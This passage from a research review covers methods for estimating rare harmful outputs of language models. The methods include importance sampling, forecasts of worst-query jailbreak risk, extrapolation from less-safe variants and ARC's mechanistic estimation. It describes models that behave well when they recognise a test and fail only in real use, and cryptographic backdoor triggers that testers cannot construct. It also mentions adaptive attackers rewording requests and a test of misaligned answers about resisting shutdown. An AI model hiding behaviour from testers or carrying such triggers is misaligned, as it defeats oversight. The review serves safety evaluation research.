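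| Target model | Target as surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning effort) | not available | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high reasoning effort) | not available | 0.034% |

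Most of these failures are not very rare, at least for such strange prompts. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four cases where both were practical. In each case, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from plain sampling. They make no claims about accuracy for much smaller probabilities. They note that ties between scores, such as two answers of the same length, can bias the estimates, and that the program doesn't correct for this.

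The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the first prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the estimate for Claude describes the model and the filter together. In nearly every GPT-5.4 answer that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, so the user would have seen no text.

### From a chosen distribution to real use

Changing the surrogate changes the distribution D, and for Nemotron Nano 9B it changed the estimate by a factor of almost 60. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using a fixed surrogate to compare models. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, Phi-4-reasoning gave an extremely long answer to every prompt, and Qwen3-14B did so about once in 250 prompts. A developer could also use a fixed surrogate to compare one model before and after a repair. But the ranking of models can change with the surrogate. Nemotron Nano 9B fails far more often than Mistral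 7B when each model is its own surrogate, but far less often when Qwen3-0.6B is the surrogate for both.

An estimate under one distribution limits the failure probability under another only if the two are not too different. Let D′ be the distribution of prompts in real use, with failure probability p′. If no failing input is more than c times as likely under D′ as under D, then

p′ ≤ c · p

With c = 10, a failure probability of one in a million under D means at most one in 100,000 in real use. But for text, c can be enormous. Suppose D draws 25 tokens independently, as in Wu and Hilton's test, and each token of some real prompt is ten times as likely in its context as under D. The whole prompt is then 10²⁵ times as likely in real use as under D. Even if p is one in a billion, the formula gives an upper bound of 10¹⁶ on p′, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

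The same arithmetic complicates one of Wu and Hilton's most ambitious proposals. They imagine a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test and causes a catastrophe only in real use. A tester could choose a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But a broad distribution gives each input a tiny probability, so the tester might have to distinguish a probability of 10⁻³⁰ from zero. Experiments so far have gone no lower than 10⁻⁹, using models of at most four layers and failures of a single token. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a harmless model couldn't meet it by accident.

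Importance sampling also requires the tester to calculate D(x) for every sampled input, and nobody has a formula for how likely a real user is to write a given prompt. Wu and Hilton suggest using another language model as the input distribution, since it assigns a probability to every text. This would replace strings of unrelated words with realistic prompts, but the estimate would still depend on how closely that model imitates real users.

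Researchers can avoid choosing a distribution of prompts by fixing one prompt and measuring how often the model's randomness leads to a bad answer. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies importance sampling to this problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method related to splitting, in which promising half-finished answers are copied.

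## How can failures in wide use be forecast from a small test?

A failure can be rare because few queries cause it, or because it is an unusual answer to an ordinary query. A model that fails once in a million uses might fail every time on one query in a million, or one time in a million on every query. The failure probability p is the same either way, but in the first case a tester has to find the right query, and an attacker who finds it will succeed on every attempt. In the second case, any query will produce the failure if it is repeated often enough.

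The elicitation probability q(x) is the chance that query x produces the failure when the model is sampled. An overall failure rate of one in a million could mean that q is 1 for one query in a million and 0 for the rest, or that q is one in a million for every query. Real models fall somewhere in between, so a forecast has to estimate how q varies from query to query.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

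Most tests sample one answer per query, which reveals little about a small q. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a standard set of requests that a model should refuse. None of the queries was worded to get around the model's safety training. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer. For the single answer, the model always chose its most likely next token.

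| Model | Single answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Taking too few samples per query can also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per query it had given harmful answers to more.

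The last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. Olmo's result suggests that if false alarms were equally common for every model, they could explain at most 17.9% of the queries, far short of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. But models refuse in different styles, and the judge may misread some styles more often than others.

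For a single query, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A tester who puts an estimated q into this formula will get an answer that is too low on average. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) demonstrates the bias in simulations and uses an estimate that avoids it:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here n is the number of answers sampled, c is the number of those that were failures, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one failure in ten answers, the simple formula gives a 41% chance of at least one failure in five attempts. The better estimate is 50%, the chance that five answers picked at random from the ten include the failure.

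This works only when k is no larger than n. To forecast further, a tester has to assume something about how q varies across queries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Ignoring the variation can distort the forecast. Suppose q is 0.2 for half of the queries and 0 for the other half, for an average of 0.1. Ten attempts at each query would succeed on 45% of the queries, but a calculation from the average alone gives 65%.

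### A straight line through the riskiest queries

A query's elicitation probability is the probability that the model responds to it with the failure being tested for. Jones and colleagues use a small set of test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries from real use. They assume that both sets come from the same distribution. Even if the model never fails during the test, the elicitation probabilities can still be measurable, because a language model assigns some probability to every possible answer.

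They first turn each q into a score:

ψ = −log(−log q)

The score uses natural logarithms. It rises with q and spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. It is −2.9 when q is 10⁻⁸, −2.2 when q is 10⁻⁴ and −0.8 when q is 0.1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, suggests that log S often approaches a straight line among the highest scores:

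log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative. Now let ψ(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(ψ(n)) = 1/n, so

−log n = a·ψ(n) + b

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print the last line with a minus sign in front of b, which doesn't follow from the line above it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version shown here.

The method finds a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum treat the i-th highest of m scores as the score that a fraction i/(m + 1) of queries exceeds. The formula q = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the forecast score ψ back to a probability q.

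Suppose a tester measures q for 1,000 queries. The highest value is 10⁻⁴, the tenth highest is 10⁻⁸, and the scores in between lie on a straight line. The two scores are −2.22 and −2.91, and about 0.1% and 1% of queries exceed them. The line through these points has a ≈ −3.32 and b ≈ −14.28. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, which gives

ψ(100,000) = −(11.51 − 14.28)/(−3.32) ≈ −0.83

and a forecast q of about 10%. In this example, every tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent of the highest q, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures.

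Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest q among the n queries. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose q exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when users ask each query once:

1 − (1 − q(x₁)) × (1 − q(x₂)) × … × (1 − q(xₙ))

Aggregate risk can be high even when every q is low, because small risks accumulate over many queries.

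### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers then measured how likely two Claude models and their base versions (the models before assistant training) were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. They forecast worst-query risk using sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

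They compared the straight line with a simpler *log-normal* forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
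| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line forecast of worst-query risk came within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. The other 28% must include some very large misses, because the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within one order of magnitude.

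The straight-line forecast underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast. A developer deciding whether to release a model would usually prefer a forecast that overestimates risk. But Jones and colleagues note that the overestimates grow as the forecast extends further beyond the test, so the safety margin isn't fixed.

The probability of one fixed sentence is quick to compute, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether any revealed a key piece of information. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because the probabilities were larger, which left less room for huge errors. When no query in the test had more than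 a 50% chance of revealing the information but at least one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

The method also worked for queries that weren't attacks. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 90,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer writes to set up an assistant. They forecast how likely the model would be, under the worst of these prompts, to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one about resisting a shutdown. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. On the harder cases, where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

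In all these experiments, the larger set had at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line twice as far on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has checked such a forecast.

### Using a less safe model to find rare answers

Measuring q by sampling takes many samples when q is small. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling, applied to the model's answers instead of its inputs. They sample from a less safe variant of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant.

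Angell and colleagues make the variant by shifting the model's activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. A larger shift makes harmful answers more common but less like those the original model would give, so the importance weights vary more and the estimate becomes noisier. To reduce this noise, they blend the variant's next-token probabilities with the original's, or let the original model finish an answer that the variant has started. They choose the settings using a small share of the queries.

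This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, so a measured rate of 0.1% is based on ten failures, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also left out queries for which ordinary sampling found no failures. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check by direct measurement.

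Long answers make the estimates even noisier. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that importance weights multiply across an answer's tokens, as they do across an image's pixels. The paper builds its proposal distribution by adjusting the model's parameters, and it treats making failures common and keeping the importance weights stable as separate problems.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

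In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri introduced *Logit Path Extrapolation*, which uses a less safe variant without reweighting its answers. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. The method samples from a blend of the two models:

blended logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × variant logits

The blend is the variant at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The tester measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, it falls tenfold for every 0.2 added to α. The predicted rate for the original model is then about 0.03%, or one in 3,200.

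Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, using harmful prompts that the model had refused in 100 out of 100 attempts. They divided these prompts into those it answered at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it never answered. The method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer runs. The test measured only how well the method sorts prompts. Its estimated rates could still be inaccurate, because a method that made every rate ten times too high could sort the prompts perfectly.

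The method also sorted prompts better than importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the less safe variant, without the blending that Angell and colleagues use to reduce noise. They say that they have only observed the straight line, and that it may not hold in other settings.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compared the error in failure rates estimated by extrapolation and by reweighting. They trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure code and wanted to know how often it still wrote insecure code. To make failures common, they reversed the change that the security training had made to the model's token probabilities, then moved the probabilities further in the same direction, beyond those of the original model.

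Their method, ALE, needs only one batch of about 1,000 judged answers. Counting the failures gives the rate at one value of α. The slope comes from the token probabilities:

slope of log(failure rate) = average over the failures of the slope of log P(answer)

If the sampled failures become less likely as the blend moves back towards the trained model, the formula shows how quickly the failure rate should fall. ALE sets its measurement points based on how far the blend's answers have moved from the original model's, which can be tracked without a judge.

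Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. The next table separates single lines of code, which usually fail in one way, from whole functions, which can fail in several. The typical error is the median factor by which an estimate missed, and the spread measures how widely the estimates scattered. For both, 1 is perfect.

| Method | Single lines: typical error | Single lines: spread | Functions: typical error | Functions: spread |
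|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (ALE) | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 |
| Reweighting the same answers | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| Reweighting with a tuned proposal | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 |

The typical errors were similar, but reweighting was sometimes far off on functions because it can count only the failures that the less safe blend writes. In one task, ALE's batch contained none of the failing programs from the direct runs. Both reweighted estimates were more than 60 times too low, while extrapolation was 31% too high. For an earlier version of the model on the same task, the batch contained most of the failing programs. Reweighting was 32% to 55% too high, and extrapolation was five times too high.

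A tester can't tell in advance which case applies without doing the direct runs, which take a lot of compute. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore report the extrapolation and use reweighting as a check. A large gap between the two results is a useful warning, though it doesn't show which one is wrong. The evidence is also limited to one model and short pieces of code.

### Sampling only from the original model

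In October 2026, Liu and colleagues adapted *weighted ensemble sampling*, a method from physics, to language models. It uses neither the less safe variant nor the straight line. The method generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It then generates the same number of continuations from each group, however many answers the group contained, and adjusts the answers' weights to compensate.

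Suppose 1,000 unfinished answers each start with a weight of 0.001. At the first pause, 990 look ordinary and 10 look as if they might become harmful. The program copies and discards answers until each group has 500. Each group keeps its total weight, 0.99 for the ordinary answers and 0.01 for the suspicious ones, so each suspicious answer now has a weight of 0.00002. If 50 of the suspicious answers turn out harmful and no other answers do, the estimated q is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%.

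Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, though poor grouping makes it noisier. The savings depend entirely on whether the groups predict which answers will fail.

They tested this on a small story-writing model that gave a toxic continuation to one prompt about once in 80,000 attempts. The best grouping used the model's activations early in the story and a toxicity score later on, which made the method about 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With the toxicity score alone, it was only 0.38 times as efficient, and with random groups 0.18 times. Even with the best grouping and 14,336 answers per run, the standard deviation of the estimates between runs was larger than the probability being estimated.

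Angell and colleagues' method varied even more between runs on this prompt. A binomial calculation suggests that it was also noisier than ordinary sampling, so its 10- to 20-fold saving doesn't carry over to every model and failure. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the average weighted-ensemble estimate was off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. These failures had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so the comparison provides little evidence about very rare ones.

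Sampling from the original model also helps if a developer later broadens the definition of a failure. When Liu and colleagues broadened it for answers they had already generated, their estimates from grouping answers by activations stayed within about 2% of the reference. Estimates from reweighted samples were about 60% too low, because the proposals used to generate those samples were designed for the old definition and rarely produced the newly included failures.

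*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* estimates how often a model trained on children's stories produces hard-to-read text, including one example that repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. The method repeatedly cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours unusual stories. It then corrects for this preference. With about the same number of generated tokens as ordinary sampling, it estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller. Some of the smallest estimates changed substantially when the researchers ran the program for longer, so they are probably reliable only to an order of magnitude. The paper suggests using such estimates for a few prompts in the forecast from Jones and colleagues, which would then cover both unusual answers and unusual queries.

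### When do the forecasts break?

Schwarzer and Niekum say the straight-line forecast depends on two assumptions: that the line stays straight up to the scale of real use, and that the test includes the riskiest kinds of query. The second assumption can be false even when the test is a random sample. Suppose a model always fails on a kind of query that makes up one in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of them, and the scores on the other queries would not reveal the problem. In real use, a million queries would produce about 100 of these failures.

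Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into parts. One is random noise, which usually makes a forecast from ten scores too high. This may explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only a third of the time. If the line bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test leaves out a kind of query, the forecast will be too low.

The researchers also tried forecasting with real prompts, which were messages that users had sent to chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic. From a small test set, they forecast the highest probability that any prompt in a larger set would make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though the larger set had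 only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

One proposal is to train the model further so that its riskiest queries fall on the line used for the forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this extra training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But without a rule that the training could only lower risk scores, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

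Forecasts also become less accurate when the users change. When Schwarzer and Niekum used only the mildest kind of password attack in the test and harsher kinds in the larger set, the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two query distributions can look almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases once the number of queries is large enough. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with real traffic after release, which would help if users change gradually.

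Even a small change in wording can change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated q was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst-case risk among the other 70% well. But a random split puts versions of the same question in both groups, so this was easier than forecasting the risk of new questions.

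An adaptive attacker can exploit both kinds of rarity by trying different wordings and repeating the ones that seem promising. With the 28% wording, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 96% of the time. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adjust their queries to the model's answers. They forecast the worst of n random queries, but an attacker who learns from each reply may find a worse one in far fewer attempts.

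The judge's errors limit how small a probability any method based on judged answers can measure. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, the estimate is half the true rate. False alarms can cause much larger errors. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, ordinary sampling gives an estimate about 100 times too high, and more samples won't correct it. The ten highest scores in a forecast could then belong to the queries whose answers the judge most often wrongly flags, rather than to the most dangerous queries.

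## Can risk be estimated without finding an input that triggers the failure?

Most estimates of failure probability start from failures, or near-failures, that a tester can produce. But a model might fail only on inputs that nobody knows how to write. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that checks every input for evidence that the year is 2032 and behaves well until it finds some. A tester could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and treat the articles as fakes.

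### Triggers that nobody can construct

Cryptography provides harder cases. A *hash function* turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. A computer can calculate a text's hash almost instantly, but for a good hash function, the best known way to find a text with a particular kind of hash is to try one text after another.

Suppose a model fails only when the hash of its prompt begins with 100 zero bits. A random prompt meets this condition with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. At a billion prompts a second, a tester would need about 40 trillion years on average to find one. Gradients and multilevel splitting don't help. Changing a single letter scrambles the whole hash, so no prompt is closer to the trigger than any other.

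A model could behave well in every test and then fail when a prompt contains the solution to a very hard puzzle. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave the example of the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Finding the factors is extremely hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. Such a trigger is dangerous if somebody can eventually send it. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a model intent on causing harm might choose a puzzle of this kind because it expects people to solve it one day.

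In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic triggers into small parts of language models, showing that such triggers can work in practice. Even a tester with full access to the weights can't construct the input that sets them off.

### Searching over descriptions or activations

In 2019, Christiano proposed a way round this problem, which Evan Hubinger developed as *relaxed adversarial training*. Ordinary adversarial training needs an input that makes the model fail. In the relaxed version, the attacker only has to describe one, for example as "a prompt that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". An overseer who can examine the model's internals then estimates

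P(C(M(x)) = 1, given that x fits the description)

and the developer trains the model to lower this estimate. The attacker no longer has to factor the number, but the overseer has to predict what the model would do with an input that nobody can run.

Hilton suggests describing a distribution of inputs. A tester who doesn't know who will be president in 2032 could fill in the name in an article at random, and do the same for other details. Almost every article would contain a mistake, but a few might be convincing. The tester would then need to estimate the tiny probability that an article triggers the failure, rather than find one that does.

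*Latent adversarial training* applies the same idea to activations. The attacker changes the numbers inside the network instead of the prompt. Let f be the network's early layers and g its later ones. Training looks for weights that minimise the average of

max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

Here x is an ordinary input, y is the correct response and L is the loss. The attacker usually finds δ with PGD, the step-by-step gradient attack.

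For example, suppose an activation a is 1 when the model detects its trigger and 0 otherwise, and the model misbehaves when the score 10a − 5 is positive. Every prompt the tester can write gives a = 0 and a score of −5. The attacker sets a to 1 directly, which raises the score to 5 and exposes the failure. If training then lowers the weight from 10 to 3, the score with the trigger falls to −2, so the model behaves well even though nobody has found the trigger.

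In 2024, Casper and colleagues compared latent training with adversarial training on inputs, using image classifiers and language models. Latent training usually gave better protection against kinds of attack that the training hadn't included, and better performance on ordinary data. Later that year, Sheshadri and colleagues aimed the attacks at specific harmful answers and removed planted behaviours from language models without knowing the triggers. Their method also made models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) than an established method that trains on adversarial prompts, and used orders of magnitude less computation. By contrast, when Hubinger and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training on their models with hidden triggers, some of the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and kept the bad behaviour.

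But latent training can also introduce a weakness. In 2025, Abbas and colleagues found that it concentrated a Llama 2 model's refusals in fewer directions of activation space. An attacker who calculated one of those directions from the trained model and removed it could suppress refusals more effectively than in models trained by other methods.

### Activations that no input produces

A latent attack can also cause false alarms because, like Ladner and Althoff's search among the activations of paraphrases, it can reach activations that no text produces. If the model fails only on those, the developer trains it against a failure that can't happen. Conversely, the attack could miss a real failure if the model checked whether its activations were consistent and behaved well whenever they weren't. The model would then pass the attack but still respond to the real trigger.

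The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that ruling out impossible activations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a function with N possible inputs outputs 0 on all of them and a 50% chance that it outputs 1 on exactly one, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of how often it outputs 1 is 1/(2N). But a method that allows only activations produced by real inputs can't give an estimate above zero unless it has, in effect, found the failing input. ARC therefore suggests tracking summary properties of the activations, such as averages and correlations, without requiring that any real set of inputs could produce all these properties at once.

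### Multiplying probabilities instead of finding a failure

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowledge of a model's structure could replace the search for a failure. Suppose an analysis of the catastrophe detector C shows that it returns 1 only when three conditions hold together. Suppose also that the conditions are independent under D and that each holds for one input in a million. Then

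p = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Suppose a model fails only when three independent conditions occur together, each with a probability of about one in a million. Sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to observe one failure. Measuring each condition separately takes about a million runs, or three million in total, and none of those runs has to be a failure.

Three million runs is only a rough figure. With a million runs per condition, a tester would see each condition once on average, but there is a 75% chance of missing at least one, which would make the estimate zero. With 100 million runs per condition, the estimate would have a standard error of about 17%. The total, 300 million runs, is still over three billion times fewer than 10¹⁸.

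As with quadratic logit decomposition, the independence assumption matters far more. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. To justify assuming independence, a tester has to know how the model computes the conditions and how they vary across inputs.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted the more precise goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It conjectures that an estimator can always do this if it is given a suitable explanation of the network, and calls this conjecture the *matching sampling principle*.

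Let M be a type of network and θ its weights. The network takes a question c and a random input x. The principle states that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π not much longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

G also has to be mechanistic and take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network. The left side is G's average squared error, and the right side is the squared error expected from averaging 1/ε² samples. If ε is 0.01, for example, G has to match the accuracy of averaging 10,000 samples.

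G has to do well on average over randomly chosen questions c, because if there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply state the answer. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers to all the questions.

ARC believes the principle because it thinks a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple analysis predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the output depends only on the first ten bits, an estimator given that explanation can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average.

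But matching sampling is not enough for rare failures. A yes-or-no event with small probability p has variance of about p, so the principle allows a squared error of ε²p. Always guessing zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller than ε²p whenever p is below ε². With a budget of 10,000 samples, a guess of zero therefore meets the standard for every failure rarer than one in 10,000. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point with a combination lock. A guess that the lock never opens is almost exactly right as an average but gives no information about whether it can open. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would greatly outperform it on trained networks, which contain a lot of structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

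### What makes an estimate mechanistic?

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimate must never rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network takes 20 bits, a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it counts only the 100 known outputs and keeps the original prediction for the rest. A mechanistic estimate of 1 would require a reason why the network always outputs 1.

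This caution seems excessive for most purposes, but it makes sense if the model may be behaving well only because it recognises a test. Its good behaviour on tested inputs would then be poor evidence of how it behaves on other inputs. ARC also applies the rule to every part of the model, so seeing two neurons active together in 100 samples doesn't justify assuming that they usually are. An estimator may still choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from them without a reason.

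A program will use the explanation π, so people don't need to understand it. ARC expects that it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Researchers do try to make circuits and labelled features readable. They can test the quality of an explanation like π directly, because a better one should produce more accurate estimates.

### Results on random networks

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything that would need explaining. Its method, *cumulant propagation*, uses how activations vary in one layer to calculate how they vary in the next.

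Suppose a neuron computes z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z also follows a bell curve, with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. We can therefore calculate the neuron's average output without running it: 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 1,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.09.

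The outputs of that neuron no longer follow a bell curve, so the next layer is harder to analyze. The method describes the activations by their *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. Raising K, the highest order tracked, takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

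Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. They proved that for a fixed number of layers, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer. With K = 3, doubling n cuts the squared error by a factor of about eight. If the required error is small enough, the best version reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, but they found the same pattern in experiments with the more common kind used in the example above.

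In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, they became worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has yet optimised the code for real hardware.

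Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability of rare events by replacing the last activation function with a test of whether a neuron's value exceeded 3. Their mechanistic estimates took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, which would usually include no examples of an event much rarer than one in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer (about one in 570,000), the estimates were typically off by less than 30%. They remained better than every alternative tested, including a guess of zero, until the probability fell to almost one in 57 million.

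This is good evidence that a program can estimate the probability of a rare event without finding an example of it. But the event was a single number crossing a threshold, the inputs followed a simple formula, and the weights were random. The earlier tests on small trained language models gave more mixed results.

A developer can also train a network on a mechanistic estimate. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* argues that ordinary training may never sample a rare, dangerous event and so never teach the model to avoid it, whereas an estimate that includes the event would penalise it from the start. Wu and colleagues used such estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

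### Why trained networks are harder

Low-order cumulants capture most of what matters in a random network. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a program that ignores them may give a very bad estimate. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each training step, and nobody has found one.

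A layer-by-layer calculation can also lose information about how a number was computed. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. An estimator that can't track how h is computed treats the two answers as separate coin flips, and so puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

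The first trained network that ARC seriously tried to explain has one very wide hidden layer with random weights, followed by a trained output layer. The explanation lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. By late 2025, ARC could calculate the estimate by brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, but it had no efficient method for more moderate widths. In 2026, ARC said that it did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which training had added structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

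Estimation remains partly unsolved even for random networks. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates on random networks with eight hidden layers. ARC acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper, and that good estimates are difficult for trained networks, even tiny ones.

### An explanation has to be found as well as exist

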